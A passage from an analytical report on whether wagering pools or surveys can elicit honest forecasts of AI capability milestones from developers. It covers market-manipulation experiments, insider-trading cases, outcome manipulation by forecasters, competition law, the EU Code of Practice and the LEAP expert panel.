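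Chen and colleagues compare this to a well-known model of the job market, in which able workers get costly degrees to distinguish themselves from less able ones. In the simplified example, the method would fail if A stood to gain more than $3.27 million, because even a report of 1 wouldn't be expensive enough to deter an impostor. Chen and colleagues' model also has equilibria in which the first trader does the same thing whatever it knows, so some information is lost, though they give reasons to think the informative equilibria are more natural.

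The method also fails if the first trader may have a large outside stake and the second trader isn't sure whether that stake exists, because a high price could then come from good evidence or from a hidden motive. AI developers are closer to this case. Outsiders know that developers have interests in the forecast, but often don't know how large those interests are, or whether fear of regulation outweighs the need for capital in a particular month.

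### Experiments with manipulators

Laboratory markets at first seemed to resist manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave participants different clues about an asset's value and let them trade. In some sessions, half of them also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, and everyone knew that these manipulators were present and had a reason to push the price up. They tried to do so, but the price stayed as accurate as in sessions without the bonus. Chen and colleagues explain that the other traders accepted lower prices to counteract the manipulators.

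In theory, manipulators can even help a prediction market. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a trader who wants the price to reach a target that other traders don't know. The more uncertain the target, the more money informed traders can make by betting against the manipulator. That gives more people a reason to become informed, which can raise average accuracy.

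Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, gave manipulators large advantages. Eight traders received weak clues about which of two events would happen, while observers watched the market and invested based on what they inferred from it. In most rounds of one treatment, the traders were joined by a manipulator who knew the true answer and held a third of all the cash. The manipulator was rewarded only for misleading the observers, so trading losses didn't matter. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when the traders had more cash. With manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was useless as a forecast.

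Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the conditions closely resemble those of the three-developer pool. In that pool, each developer supplies a third of the money, and one that stands to lose $1 billion from a pause would hardly notice losing a few million dollars on its wager. In the experiment, the manipulators mostly distorted completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. A pool that takes a single report from each developer has no second source of information like these offers.

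In a later experiment, manipulators damaged people's confidence in the price more than the price itself. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had eight traders bet on which of three states was true, and then had four managers vote on a policy. Sometimes two of the traders could earn a large bonus if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Prices pointed to the true state in over 90 percent of markets without manipulators, 75 percent when everyone knew manipulators were present, and 68 percent when they were present but the other participants knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of this.

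The managers could have profited from following the prices even with manipulators present. But they often ignored the prices or acted against them, and did worse on average than if they had disregarded the market altogether. When there were no manipulators but the managers suspected there might be, they gave up 37 percent of what the right policy could have earned them. A regulator that knows developers have billions at stake might likewise reject an honest forecast, which would make the pool useless.

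In the largest test outside the laboratory, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*) randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups. They traded to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and to lower it by 5 points in the second, and did not trade in the third. The trades contained no information, yet the initial 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

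Other traders corrected the price faster in markets with more traders. They reversed 33 percent of the change within a week in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Where traders could also consult a forecast for the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the figure was 47 percent, against 23 percent elsewhere, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these characteristics at random, so they can't be sure the extra traders caused the faster correction. They suspect their price changes lasted partly because the changes were small enough to look plausible. A developer that distorted its forecast by a few points would have the same advantage.

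Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. A follow-up in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars also found that prices only partly recovered. Moving a price by 4 points cost an average of $15.72.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated election market with one rich, biased bettor. The bettor moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, which is another reason to worry about concentrated money. The effect faded as other bettors traded against it, but it lasted longer when they learned slowly or followed the crowd.

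### Why nobody would correct a three-firm pool

In all these markets, traders have a reason to correct a manipulated price, though the correction may be slow and incomplete. If a manipulator pushes the price of a share worth 60 cents down to 40 cents, anyone who notices can buy it and expect to make 20 cents.

In the developers' pool, the other participants would not correct a misreport. Everyone submits a sealed report, and the pooled forecast appears only after the reports are final. Even if B learned that A had reported 0.5 instead of 0.8, B's best report would not change. B and C would collect the money A lost by misreporting, but they would not move the forecast back.

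Letting the developers revise their reports wouldn't be enough to correct the forecast. They are the only participants with the relevant evidence, and if they all want the forecast to be low, none of them will push it up. That requires informed traders without the same stake, and there may be few outside the companies. Employees might qualify, but many own shares in their employer.

The operator could let outsiders wager too. If they added $100 million to the original $30 million, A's shift in the $12 million example would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. Most of that improvement would come from reducing A's weight in the pooled forecast to 8 percent, which also means the forecast would reflect little of what A knows. If the client went back to a simple average of the three developers' reports, A would shift its report by about 0.22, because the outsiders' money would have raised the penalty for misreporting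 by less than half.

### Whether rivals would share at all

Even developers that couldn't lie might prefer to withhold what they know. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this choice in models where competing firms decide, before they learn anything, whether to share what they will learn. Firms in these models can only share true information, so economists can study the incentive to conceal separately from the incentive to lie.

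Xavier Vives's *Duopoly Information Equilibrium* (1984) considers two firms that sell competing products and are unsure how strong demand will be. The firms share their information about demand if they compete on price, but not if they compete by choosing how much to produce. Esther Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) also finds that firms that choose quantities don't share information about demand.

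Suppose A and B each decide how much computing capacity to build for identical services, and the size of the market depends on whether AI reaches the milestone. Only A knows whether it will. If A keeps this secret, it can expand in a large market while B builds for an average one. In the standard model with linear demand, this adds σ²/4 to A's average profit, where σ² is the variance of the market's size. If A shares the information, both firms expand in the large market, and each firm's average profit rises by σ²/9 instead. A loses more than half the value of its information and B gains less than A loses, so no payment from B could make sharing worthwhile for both.

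With price competition, the effect is reversed. When both firms know that demand is strong, both charge more, and each benefits from the other's higher price at customers' expense.

Firms treat news about their own costs differently. A firm that has found a cheaper way to produce may want its rivals to know, because they will expect it to expand and will cut their own output. Gal-Or showed in 1986 that quantity-setting firms share such news, while price-setting firms hide it. Michael Raith's *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1996) brought most of these results into one framework, where a firm's incentive to share depends mainly on whether the news concerns one firm or the whole market, and on how rivals respond to it.

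Evidence about a capability milestone usually contains both kinds of news. Rivals that hear of A's successful training run learn that the method works, which helps everyone, and that A is ahead, which might persuade some of them to give up. But these models describe markets, not races, and in a race, a rival that learns it is slightly behind may spend more to catch up. Anthropic's redactions suggest that at least one developer is more worried about helping its competitors than hopeful of discouraging them.

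A developer would share its forecast most willingly if its rivals never saw the pooled result. Sending that result only to a regulator would remove most of the commercial reason for silence, as well as the temptation to impress investors. But only the regulator can order a pause, and the risk of a pause is a developer's strongest reason to report a low number.

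## Release-date bets and developers who control the outcome

Employees of AI companies already have somewhere to bet on what they know. Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, offer contracts on events such as the release of a new model. These markets are a natural test of whether inside knowledge about AI is worth money. The mechanisms for pooling developers' forecasts assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome, and these markets show that the assumption is weak, because a company decides when to release its own model. The figures for A, B and C below are again illustrative calculations.

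### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. The timing raised suspicions that the accounts' owners worked for OpenAI, but the trades don't show who they were.

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 cryptocurrency wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5, and whether Sam Altman would keep his job as chief executive. Two days after the board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return.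 The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history were used to bet $309,486 on the right outcome.

That is suggestive but far from proof. Unusual Whales chose the trades using factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. Without a count of the new wallets that made large bets and lost, it is hard to know how often this method would flag a lucky outsider. One person could also own all 13 wallets, and an attentive outsider can sometimes guess a launch date from public hints.

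The dismissal of an OpenAI employee, which became public in February 2026, is better established. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had investigated the employee and concluded that they had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't name the employee or disclose the trades, so outsiders don't know whether this person bet on a release date, made a profit or owned any of the 60 wallets.

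### The charges against a Google engineer

The best-documented case involves confidential company data, not AI capabilities. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The office alleges that he looked up internal data behind Google's Year in Search, its annual list of popular searches, and bet on the results before Google published them. According to the office's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

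If the allegations are true, the information was very valuable. Spagnuolo bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025 when Polymarket's price implied a probability close to zero, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). Discord and X users had publicly guessed that the account belonged to an insider before the authorities acted, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*.

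The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, brought a parallel civil case. It wants Spagnuolo to give up his profits, pay restitution and penalties, and be banned from trading (CFTC, 2026).

Spagnuolo's lawyers filed a motion to dismiss the criminal case on 2 September, the latest reported step. They argue, according to Wired's account in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), that the bets were ordinary gambling outside the reach of commodities law, that the US has no authority over an Italian living in Zurich who used a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. They don't flatly deny that he made money from internal information.

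The argument about commercial value matters most for AI developers. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that Google restricts access to the results because an early leak could reduce advertising revenue and the value of a coordinated launch. Yet Google told ABC News that Spagnuolo had used a tool available to all employees. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* says the alleged harm to Google may also be the government's best reason for applying US law abroad. An AI developer could much more easily show that an unreleased model's test scores were valuable, and it usually shares those scores with far fewer people.

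### What US rules forbid

The main US provision on trading with private information in these markets is CFTC Rule 180.1, which bans fraud. Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that trading on information that other traders lack is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who secretly bets on an employer's plans fits that description.

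Exchanges can set stricter rules, and their attitudes have changed. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". A price that reflects inside information is a better forecast, but the profit comes from other traders, and the information belongs to the employer. In early 2026, Kalshi banned two people accused of insider trading and said it did not allow the practice, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In a 25 February advisory about two cases on Kalshi, the CFTC's enforcement division reminded exchanges that they must monitor their own markets, according to the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

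Courts haven't settled how far federal law applies. The government treats Spagnuolo's bets as swaps, broadly, contracts whose payout depends on an event with economic consequences. US courts disagree about whether sports contracts qualify, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. The question also arises in the case against Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier who pleaded not guilty to making fraudulent bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors argued in October 2026 that such contracts "are inherently economic", as Tupikova reported in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (2026). He was due to stand trial in New York in December with the question still open, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026). A contract on a major AI capability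 seems easier to call economic than one on a singer's popularity, but a court could disagree.

A new CFTC rule should make anonymous betting on regulated exchanges harder. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

Company policies have been slower to change. In March 2026, Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and funds and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). OpenAI was an exception and had recently updated its policy to ban employees from betting with confidential information. Google declined to comment then, but after Spagnuolo's arrest in May it called such bets a serious breach of its policies.

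### An employee's bet and a company's report

The cases suggest that people inside technology companies can know things that a public market badly misprices. They are much weaker evidence that developers can forecast capabilities. Someone may know that OpenAI has decided to launch a model on Thursday but have no idea how well it will do on a hard mathematics test.

A company that reports its own forecast is also in a different legal position from an employee who bets against company policy, because the company owns the information and can choose to disclose it. Under the rule Levin and colleagues describe, a developer would breach no duty by using its own test results, unless it owed confidentiality to someone else, such as a customer whose data it had used. But they identify a separate risk: traders who can influence the event itself, and do so to win a bet, could face disciplinary action,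 legal liability or a criminal conviction.

A profit of $16,000 may tempt an employee, but it is too small to matter to a frontier developer. The developer can change a launch date, which an employee usually can't. Evidence that employees respond to betting profits is therefore a poor guide to how a company would behave.

A wagering pool would also create new inside information that employees could exploit. Anyone at A who knew the company had reported 0.8 could use that knowledge to bet on a public market, even without seeing the training results behind the number. A developer would need to limit who saw its report and forbid those people from trading on related questions.

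### How much the wagers reward each outcome

With honest reports and $10 million wagers, A is $5.33 million better off if AI reaches the milestone than if AI misses it. B and C are better off if AI misses it, B by $0.67 million and C by $4.67 million.

These sums are small compared with the value of a successful product. At the end of 2025, the annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged about $10 billion. A launch that raised such a company's revenue by 1 percent for a year would bring in about $100 million, some 19 times what A gains from reaching the milestone, so a sensible company would not abandon it to win $5 million.

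Delaying a launch by a few days is much cheaper than abandoning it. Suppose C reports 0.3, then makes unexpected progress, and in mid-December has the only model that can reach the milestone before the 31 December deadline. If the launch would earn $100 million spread evenly over a year, each day of delay costs C about $270,000 in revenue. C would still make a net gain by holding the model back for up to 17 days, which is long enough to miss the deadline.

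C can do this only because no other developer is ready. When a question counts any company's model, a single developer can reach the milestone, but AI misses it only if every capable developer holds back or fails. A can therefore act on its incentive to bring about success more easily than C can act on its incentive to prevent it.

### Timing, silence and training for the test

If the question counts the highest published score, a developer can influence the outcome by releasing the model on time but withholding its test result. This works only until an outsider tests the model, so it is most useful near the deadline or when the test questions are private.

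A developer that wants AI to reach the milestone can train its model on problems that closely resemble the test. This could raise the score without improving the wider ability the client cares about. The developer could also publish several versions of a result and emphasise the best, unless the rules forbid that.

Suppose that such training would cost A $900,000 and raise the probability of reaching the milestone from 0.8 to 0.95. If A has already reported 0.8, the higher probability is worth 0.15 times $5.33 million, or $800,000, so the training doesn't pay. But if A plans the training before it reports, it can honestly report 0.95. Its expected profit from the wagers then rises from $1.13 million to $2.08 million, which more than covers the cost.

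The reason is that confident forecasts are more profitable when they are right. If B and C report 0.5 and 0.3, A's expected profit from an honest report of *p*, in millions of dollars, is:

0.07 + 6.67 × (*p* − 0.4)²

The 0.4 is the average of B's and C's reports. A earns more as the true probability moves away from that average in either direction. If A could guarantee success, it would report 1 and make $2.47 million. If it could guarantee failure, it would report 0 and make $1.13 million, the same as it expects now.

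A reports honestly throughout this example, and the weighted-score mechanism still makes that A's best strategy, because A's chosen action determines what A believes. But the pooled forecast now partly measures A's willingness to train for the test, and B and C lose money because they didn't know A's plan. After one or two such losses, they may refuse to bet on any outcome A can decide. A question about A's own release date would have this problem from the start, since no sensible rival would bet against A.

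### Forecasters who decide the result

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study an extreme version of the problem. They point out that software releases, like elections and sports, are a classic success of prediction markets, and that traders sometimes have an advantage because they have power over the event.

Their model has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each hold a private clue. Alice trades first and moves the price from one half to a number of her choice. Bob trades next, but there is a known probability that he doesn't turn up. Finally, each casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the average of the two decides what the contract is worth. The votes stand for any action that affects the result. Bob votes according to his clue if he hasn't traded, and for whatever makes him the most money if he has.

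Alice will always vote in the direction she moved the price. Under a market version of the Brier score, Bob's profit is the score of his price minus the score of Alice's. Suppose Alice moves the price to 0.7. If Bob also votes 1, the contract is worth 1, and he gains 0.3², or 0.09 points, by moving the price to 1. If he votes 0, the contract is worth 0.5, and he gains only 0.2², or 0.04 points, so he votes with Alice. If she had moved the price to 0.8, the two gains would be reversed and he would vote against her.

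Alice can move the price as far as 0.75 and still count on Bob's vote. If she moves it to 0.75, she earns 0.19 points and he earns 0.06. At $10 million per point, they would together take $2.5 million from the operator, and neither vote would depend on Bob's clue. The final price would be perfectly accurate because their votes had determined the outcome.

Chakraborty and Das find that the price stays informative only if Bob is sufficiently unlikely to trade. Alice then has to predict an honest vote, so her price reflects what she knows. In one of their examples, she thinks Bob's clue has a 75 percent chance of pointing to a vote of 1. Under the Brier score, she chooses the informative price only if Bob has more than about a 95 percent chance of not trading. Otherwise she sets the price at 0.75, which the scoring rule fixes in advance. This is awkward for AI forecasting, because an operator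 wants every leading developer in the pool, and those developers can also decide the result.

The developers' pool differs from this model in two helpful ways. Its reports are sealed, so B can't see A's report and respond to it. Its gains and losses also sum to zero, so B and C lose whatever A gains from success, and the developers can't profit as a group by choosing the outcome.

Money from a client removes that second protection. If a client pays developers for improving on its forecast, all three can report a probability of 1, and one of them can then make sure AI reaches the milestone. A refund clause for bad forecasts wouldn't deter them, because they would never owe a refund if they could guarantee the result.

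### Paying forecasters not to interfere

A company that lets employees bet on whether it will release a product successfully can give an employee a reason to sabotage the work. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give this example in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, and work out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for making the client worse off.

A simple version adds a bonus that depends on the outcome but not on the report. Suppose a government wants AI to miss a dangerous milestone. It pays A $6.67 million per point of Brier score, which penalizes misreporting as much as the $10 million wagers do. If A believes there is a 0.8 chance that AI will reach the milestone, it expects to score 0.84 points. If A could guarantee reaching the milestone by rushing the capability, it would report 1 and score a full point, earning $1.07 million more than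 it otherwise expects.

Now the government adds one point, worth $6.67 million, if AI misses the milestone. With an honest report of 0.8, A expects 0.84 points plus 0.20 from the bonus, or 1.04. Rushing to guarantee success would still earn one point, which is now less than A expects without rushing. Honest reporting is still A's best strategy because the report doesn't affect the bonus.

This approach is expensive because B and C might also be able to rush the capability. Each would need its own bonus, so the government would owe an extra $20 million if AI missed the milestone. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the cost of a safe mechanism relative to an unsafe one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The bonus also removes only the incentive that the scoring rule created, so it wouldn't stop A from rushing a product worth $100 million.

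### What the practical remedies cost

Independent testing deals best with withheld results. Every developer would agree in advance to hand over its strongest model on the deadline, released or not, and an outside organisation would run the agreed test. A developer could no longer win by delaying a launch or staying silent about a score. If the questions were new and secret, developers would also find it harder to train for them.

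But the tester would need access to every company's most valuable secret at the same time, and would have to write new questions for each milestone. A developer could still hand over a weaker model or stop training early, and the tester might not be able to tell. The tester's staff would also know the result before anyone else, and people have allegedly traded on that kind of information.

Questions about the whole field give each company less control than questions about its own models. Suppose the milestone counts if any of the three developers reaches it, and A thinks B and C each have an independent 50% chance of doing so. A's decision then matters only if both of them fail, which has a 25% chance of happening, so A's expected incentive to bring about success falls from $5.33 million to $1.33 million.

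Requiring at least two developers to succeed could make the bet less safe, because A's decision would then matter whenever exactly one of its rivals succeeded, which would happen half the time. The operator would need to consider which developer is likely to decide the outcome, and that changes as developers catch up with one another or fall behind.

Broad questions also draw less on private evidence. A may know almost everything about its own next model and little about its rivals' models. As a question depends more on other companies, A becomes less able to manipulate it, but A's report also adds less to public information.

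**Caps on wagers** are the easiest remedy to apply. They reduce what a developer can gain by changing the outcome, but they equally reduce the penalty for a false report. The table assumes that the three developers wager equal amounts. Its last column shows how far developer A would shift its report if each unit of the pooled forecast were worth $12 million to it.

| Wager by each developer | A's gain if AI reaches the milestone instead of missing it | Average cost to A of a 0.1 misreport | A's best shift in its report |
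|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $53.3 million | $667,000 | 0.03 |
| $10 million | $5.33 million | $66,700 | 0.30 |
| $1 million | $533,000 | $6,670 | to the limit |
| $100,000 | $53,300 | $667 | to the limit |

The wagers should therefore be large compared with what a developer gains by influencing the forecast, and small compared with what it would cost to change the outcome. There may be no amount that meets both conditions. If the wagers are $100 million each, A has little reason to distort its report but could gain $53 million by training for the test. If they are $1 million each, A has little reason to interfere with the result, but even a modest interest in influencing the forecast is enough to make its report useless.

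A cap also limits bets only inside the pool. A developer could bet more on the same milestone in a public market, perhaps through a new wallet with no trading history. The operator could make participants promise not to, but it would depend on outside exchanges or people online to catch anyone who did.

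## Competition law, and forecasts gathered without wagers

Competition authorities are suspicious of competitors that exchange information about the future, as AI developers would by pooling their forecasts. EU fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so a developer would probably have its lawyers review a wagering pool before its forecasters looked at it. The figures for A, B and C below are again illustrative calculations.

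### What competitors may tell one another

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and an exchange of information can be enough. Under the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the ban applies if an exchange of sensitive information is likely to influence competitors' strategy, notably by reducing uncertainty about what a rival will do (Norton Rose Fulbright, *The new Horizontal Guidelines*). The Commission treats some exchanges as unlawful without having to show that they affected the market, including exchanges about future prices, production capacity and product characteristics that matter to consumers. An AI model's capabilities could easily fall into the last category.

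A company can break the rule just by receiving a rival's sensitive information. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the Commission presumes that the company will use what it receives. The company has to rebut that presumption actively, for example by making clear that it doesn't want the information or by reporting it to the authorities. A developer that joined a pool to receive the forecast could hardly do either.

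Hiring an independent operator doesn't solve the competition-law problem. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that competitors may be colluding if they feed sensitive information into one IT company's shared pricing tool. The operator can also be liable. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings and handled data for chemical cartels.

The closest decided case is *John Deere v Commission*, which concerned tractor sales in the UK. A data company used vehicle registrations to prepare regular reports for eight suppliers that together held almost 90 percent of the market. The reports showed each rival's sales in small areas but contained no prices or plans. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992 because, with so few suppliers, each could quickly see when a rival was winning customers and respond, which left little reason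 to compete for them. It did not object to industry totals that hid individual companies' sales. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998, although the Commission had not proved that the exchange had actually harmed buyers.

US courts usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits, a test called the "rule of reason". In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee sued 14 oil companies that had shared salary data through a consultant. The appeals court let the case proceed and considered how concentrated the market was, how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them.

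US companies have little official guidance beyond such cases. In December 2024 the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines had included "safety zones" for low-risk arrangements, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In a request for public comments on possible new guidelines, DOJ and FTC (2026) acknowledged that the withdrawal had "left the industry without guidance in this important area". The FTC lists information and data sharing among the topics that may need guidance.

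The DOJ is still interested in information exchanges run by third parties. In March 2026 it filed a statement in a lawsuit accusing turkey producers of swapping confidential price data through Agri Stats, a benchmarking service, and using the data to cut supply. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the DOJ took no position on the merits.

### How a pool of three would fare

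The most concrete test for surveys of competitors comes from a health care policy that the US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023. Under that policy, they would not normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, no company accounted for more than 25 percent of a figure, and readers couldn't identify any company's data. The policy never covered AI, and meeting its conditions would no longer protect a company from a challenge.

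A, B and C do not meet the numerical threshold, because there are only three of them and each supplies a third of the pooled forecast. They would meet it if two more developers joined and all five wagered equally. The EU has no equivalent threshold. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that the Commission decides case by case and does not exempt an exchange merely because of the information's age or how often companies share it.

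A pool of forecasts cannot pass the test of age and still be useful. Publishing the forecasts three months after the deadline would satisfy the old US policy, but by then the outcome would be known. Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* lists future capacity changes and future commercial strategy among the Commission's particular concerns. The wording of the question can reduce the problem. "Will any model score 70 percent on this test by December?" reveals less about A's plans than "Will A release such a model?" But A's answer of 0.8 to the first question may still reflect a model that it has almost finished.

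Averaging the reports offers little protection, because in a pool of three, A can work out the other two reports from the pooled forecast and its own payment. A would then know the other developers' forecasts, whereas the tractor suppliers learned only about past sales.

As with trade secrets, the best defence is to send the pooled forecast only to a client such as a government institute and to settle many milestones in one payment. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that the Commission recognises firewalls and "clean teams", small groups kept apart from commercial staff, as ways to prevent harmful exchanges. Each developer could have such a team prepare its report.

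Publishing the forecast would let customers use it too, but it wouldn't remove the risk. The Commission investigated container shipping lines for publicly announcing planned price rises, because rivals could have used the announcements to decide what to charge. The case ended in 2016 with binding promises from the companies and no finding that they had broken the law.

A competition authority would also ask how the exchange could hurt customers. If C learned that its rivals were far from the milestone, it could spend less on research or hold back a better model. The authority would count the delay as harm, though some people worried about AI safety might welcome it. The developers could seek an exemption by arguing that the public benefits outweighed the harm. In the EU, they would have to show that the exchange was indispensable to those benefits, which would be difficult if a regulator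 could get the same forecasts by asking each company separately.

### Confidential estimates for a regulator

The EU already asks for something similar. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. For each risk, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

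The code lets a signatory take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". This doesn't exempt developers from competition law, because the code also says that any information sharing must comply with EU law.

Each company puts its estimates in its safety framework and sends the framework, unredacted, to the Commission's AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval. Rivals needn't see the estimates, because EU confidentiality rules protect the framework once the Office has it, and the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

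None of the code's ten commitments requires a company or the AI Office to compare an old estimate of when a model would pass a tier with the date on which a model actually passed it. The closest provision to such a check concerns safety margins, for which signatories consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Signatories also reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model, and they promise their best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates.

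The AI Office could keep the old frameworks and score the estimates itself, but a range of "six to 36 months" is hard to get wrong, so the office would need a probability for each date. Another problem is that the companies write their own tiers and can change them, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025.

Without a wager or a score, a developer pays nothing for misreporting. In the earlier example, A gains $12 million for each unit the pooled forecast falls, and its rivals' wagers keep its report at 0.5, but it would report 0 without any wagers. The AI Act does allow fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to a formal request for information. But it could take a long record to show that a company didn't believe the probability it reported. If A always reported 0.5 when it believed 0.8, the office would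 need about 11 unrelated milestones before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If A reported 0.7 instead, the office would need about 84.

The method takes little extra work, because developers that sign the code have to write the frameworks anyway. Competitors also exchange no information unless they choose to produce estimates together. But the code covers only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

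### A panel of experts

A survey can gather forecasts from individuals without involving their employers. The largest regular one on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2026 forecasts of METR's time horizon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly surveys. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

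Few of these people work for frontier developers. Of the 339 experts, 20 were at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. Staff of the companies behind the most computing-intensive models made up 18 percent of the original target group but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers extra weight to compensate. The weighting corrects the balance of opinion, but it can't add evidence that the staff who didn't respond would have had.

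The panel also loses some of the best evidence from those who do take part. Murphy and colleagues mention that several members skip questions because they have inside information. Those members are behaving properly towards their employers, but the survey therefore works least well on the questions developers know most about.

Experts earn $2,000 a year for completing all the surveys, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The organisers use the Brier score for probabilities and other proper scoring rules for quantities. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can encourage extreme forecasts. The prizes are a modest incentive for well-paid AI researchers, but someone answering privately has less reason to lie than a company whose forecast may influence a regulator.

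The survey forecasts so far have been too cautious about mathematics. In the first survey, in summer 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23 percent of the experts had a median forecast of 90 percent or more. AI had passed both marks by September 2026. In the second survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

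More developers on the panel might have helped, but there is little evidence for that. Murphy and colleagues found that industry experts' forecasts rarely differed significantly from those of academics and policy specialists. Inside knowledge may add little, or the industry experts may not have had much of it, since only about a quarter of them work for the leading companies and some of those skip the relevant questions.

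The panel records how opinions change. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such broad questions are hard to include in a pool that settles one milestone at a time, because no judge could decide who had won.

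Answers to broad questions can also be misinterpreted. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23 percent, which the organisers at first presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

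If everyone completed 12 surveys a year, the basic payments would come to about $870,000, plus prizes and staff. The legal risk is small because people give personal opinions and the organisers publish medians for large groups. The risk would grow if employees began to answer from confidential results, which could breach their contracts and might turn the survey into an exchange of information between their employers.

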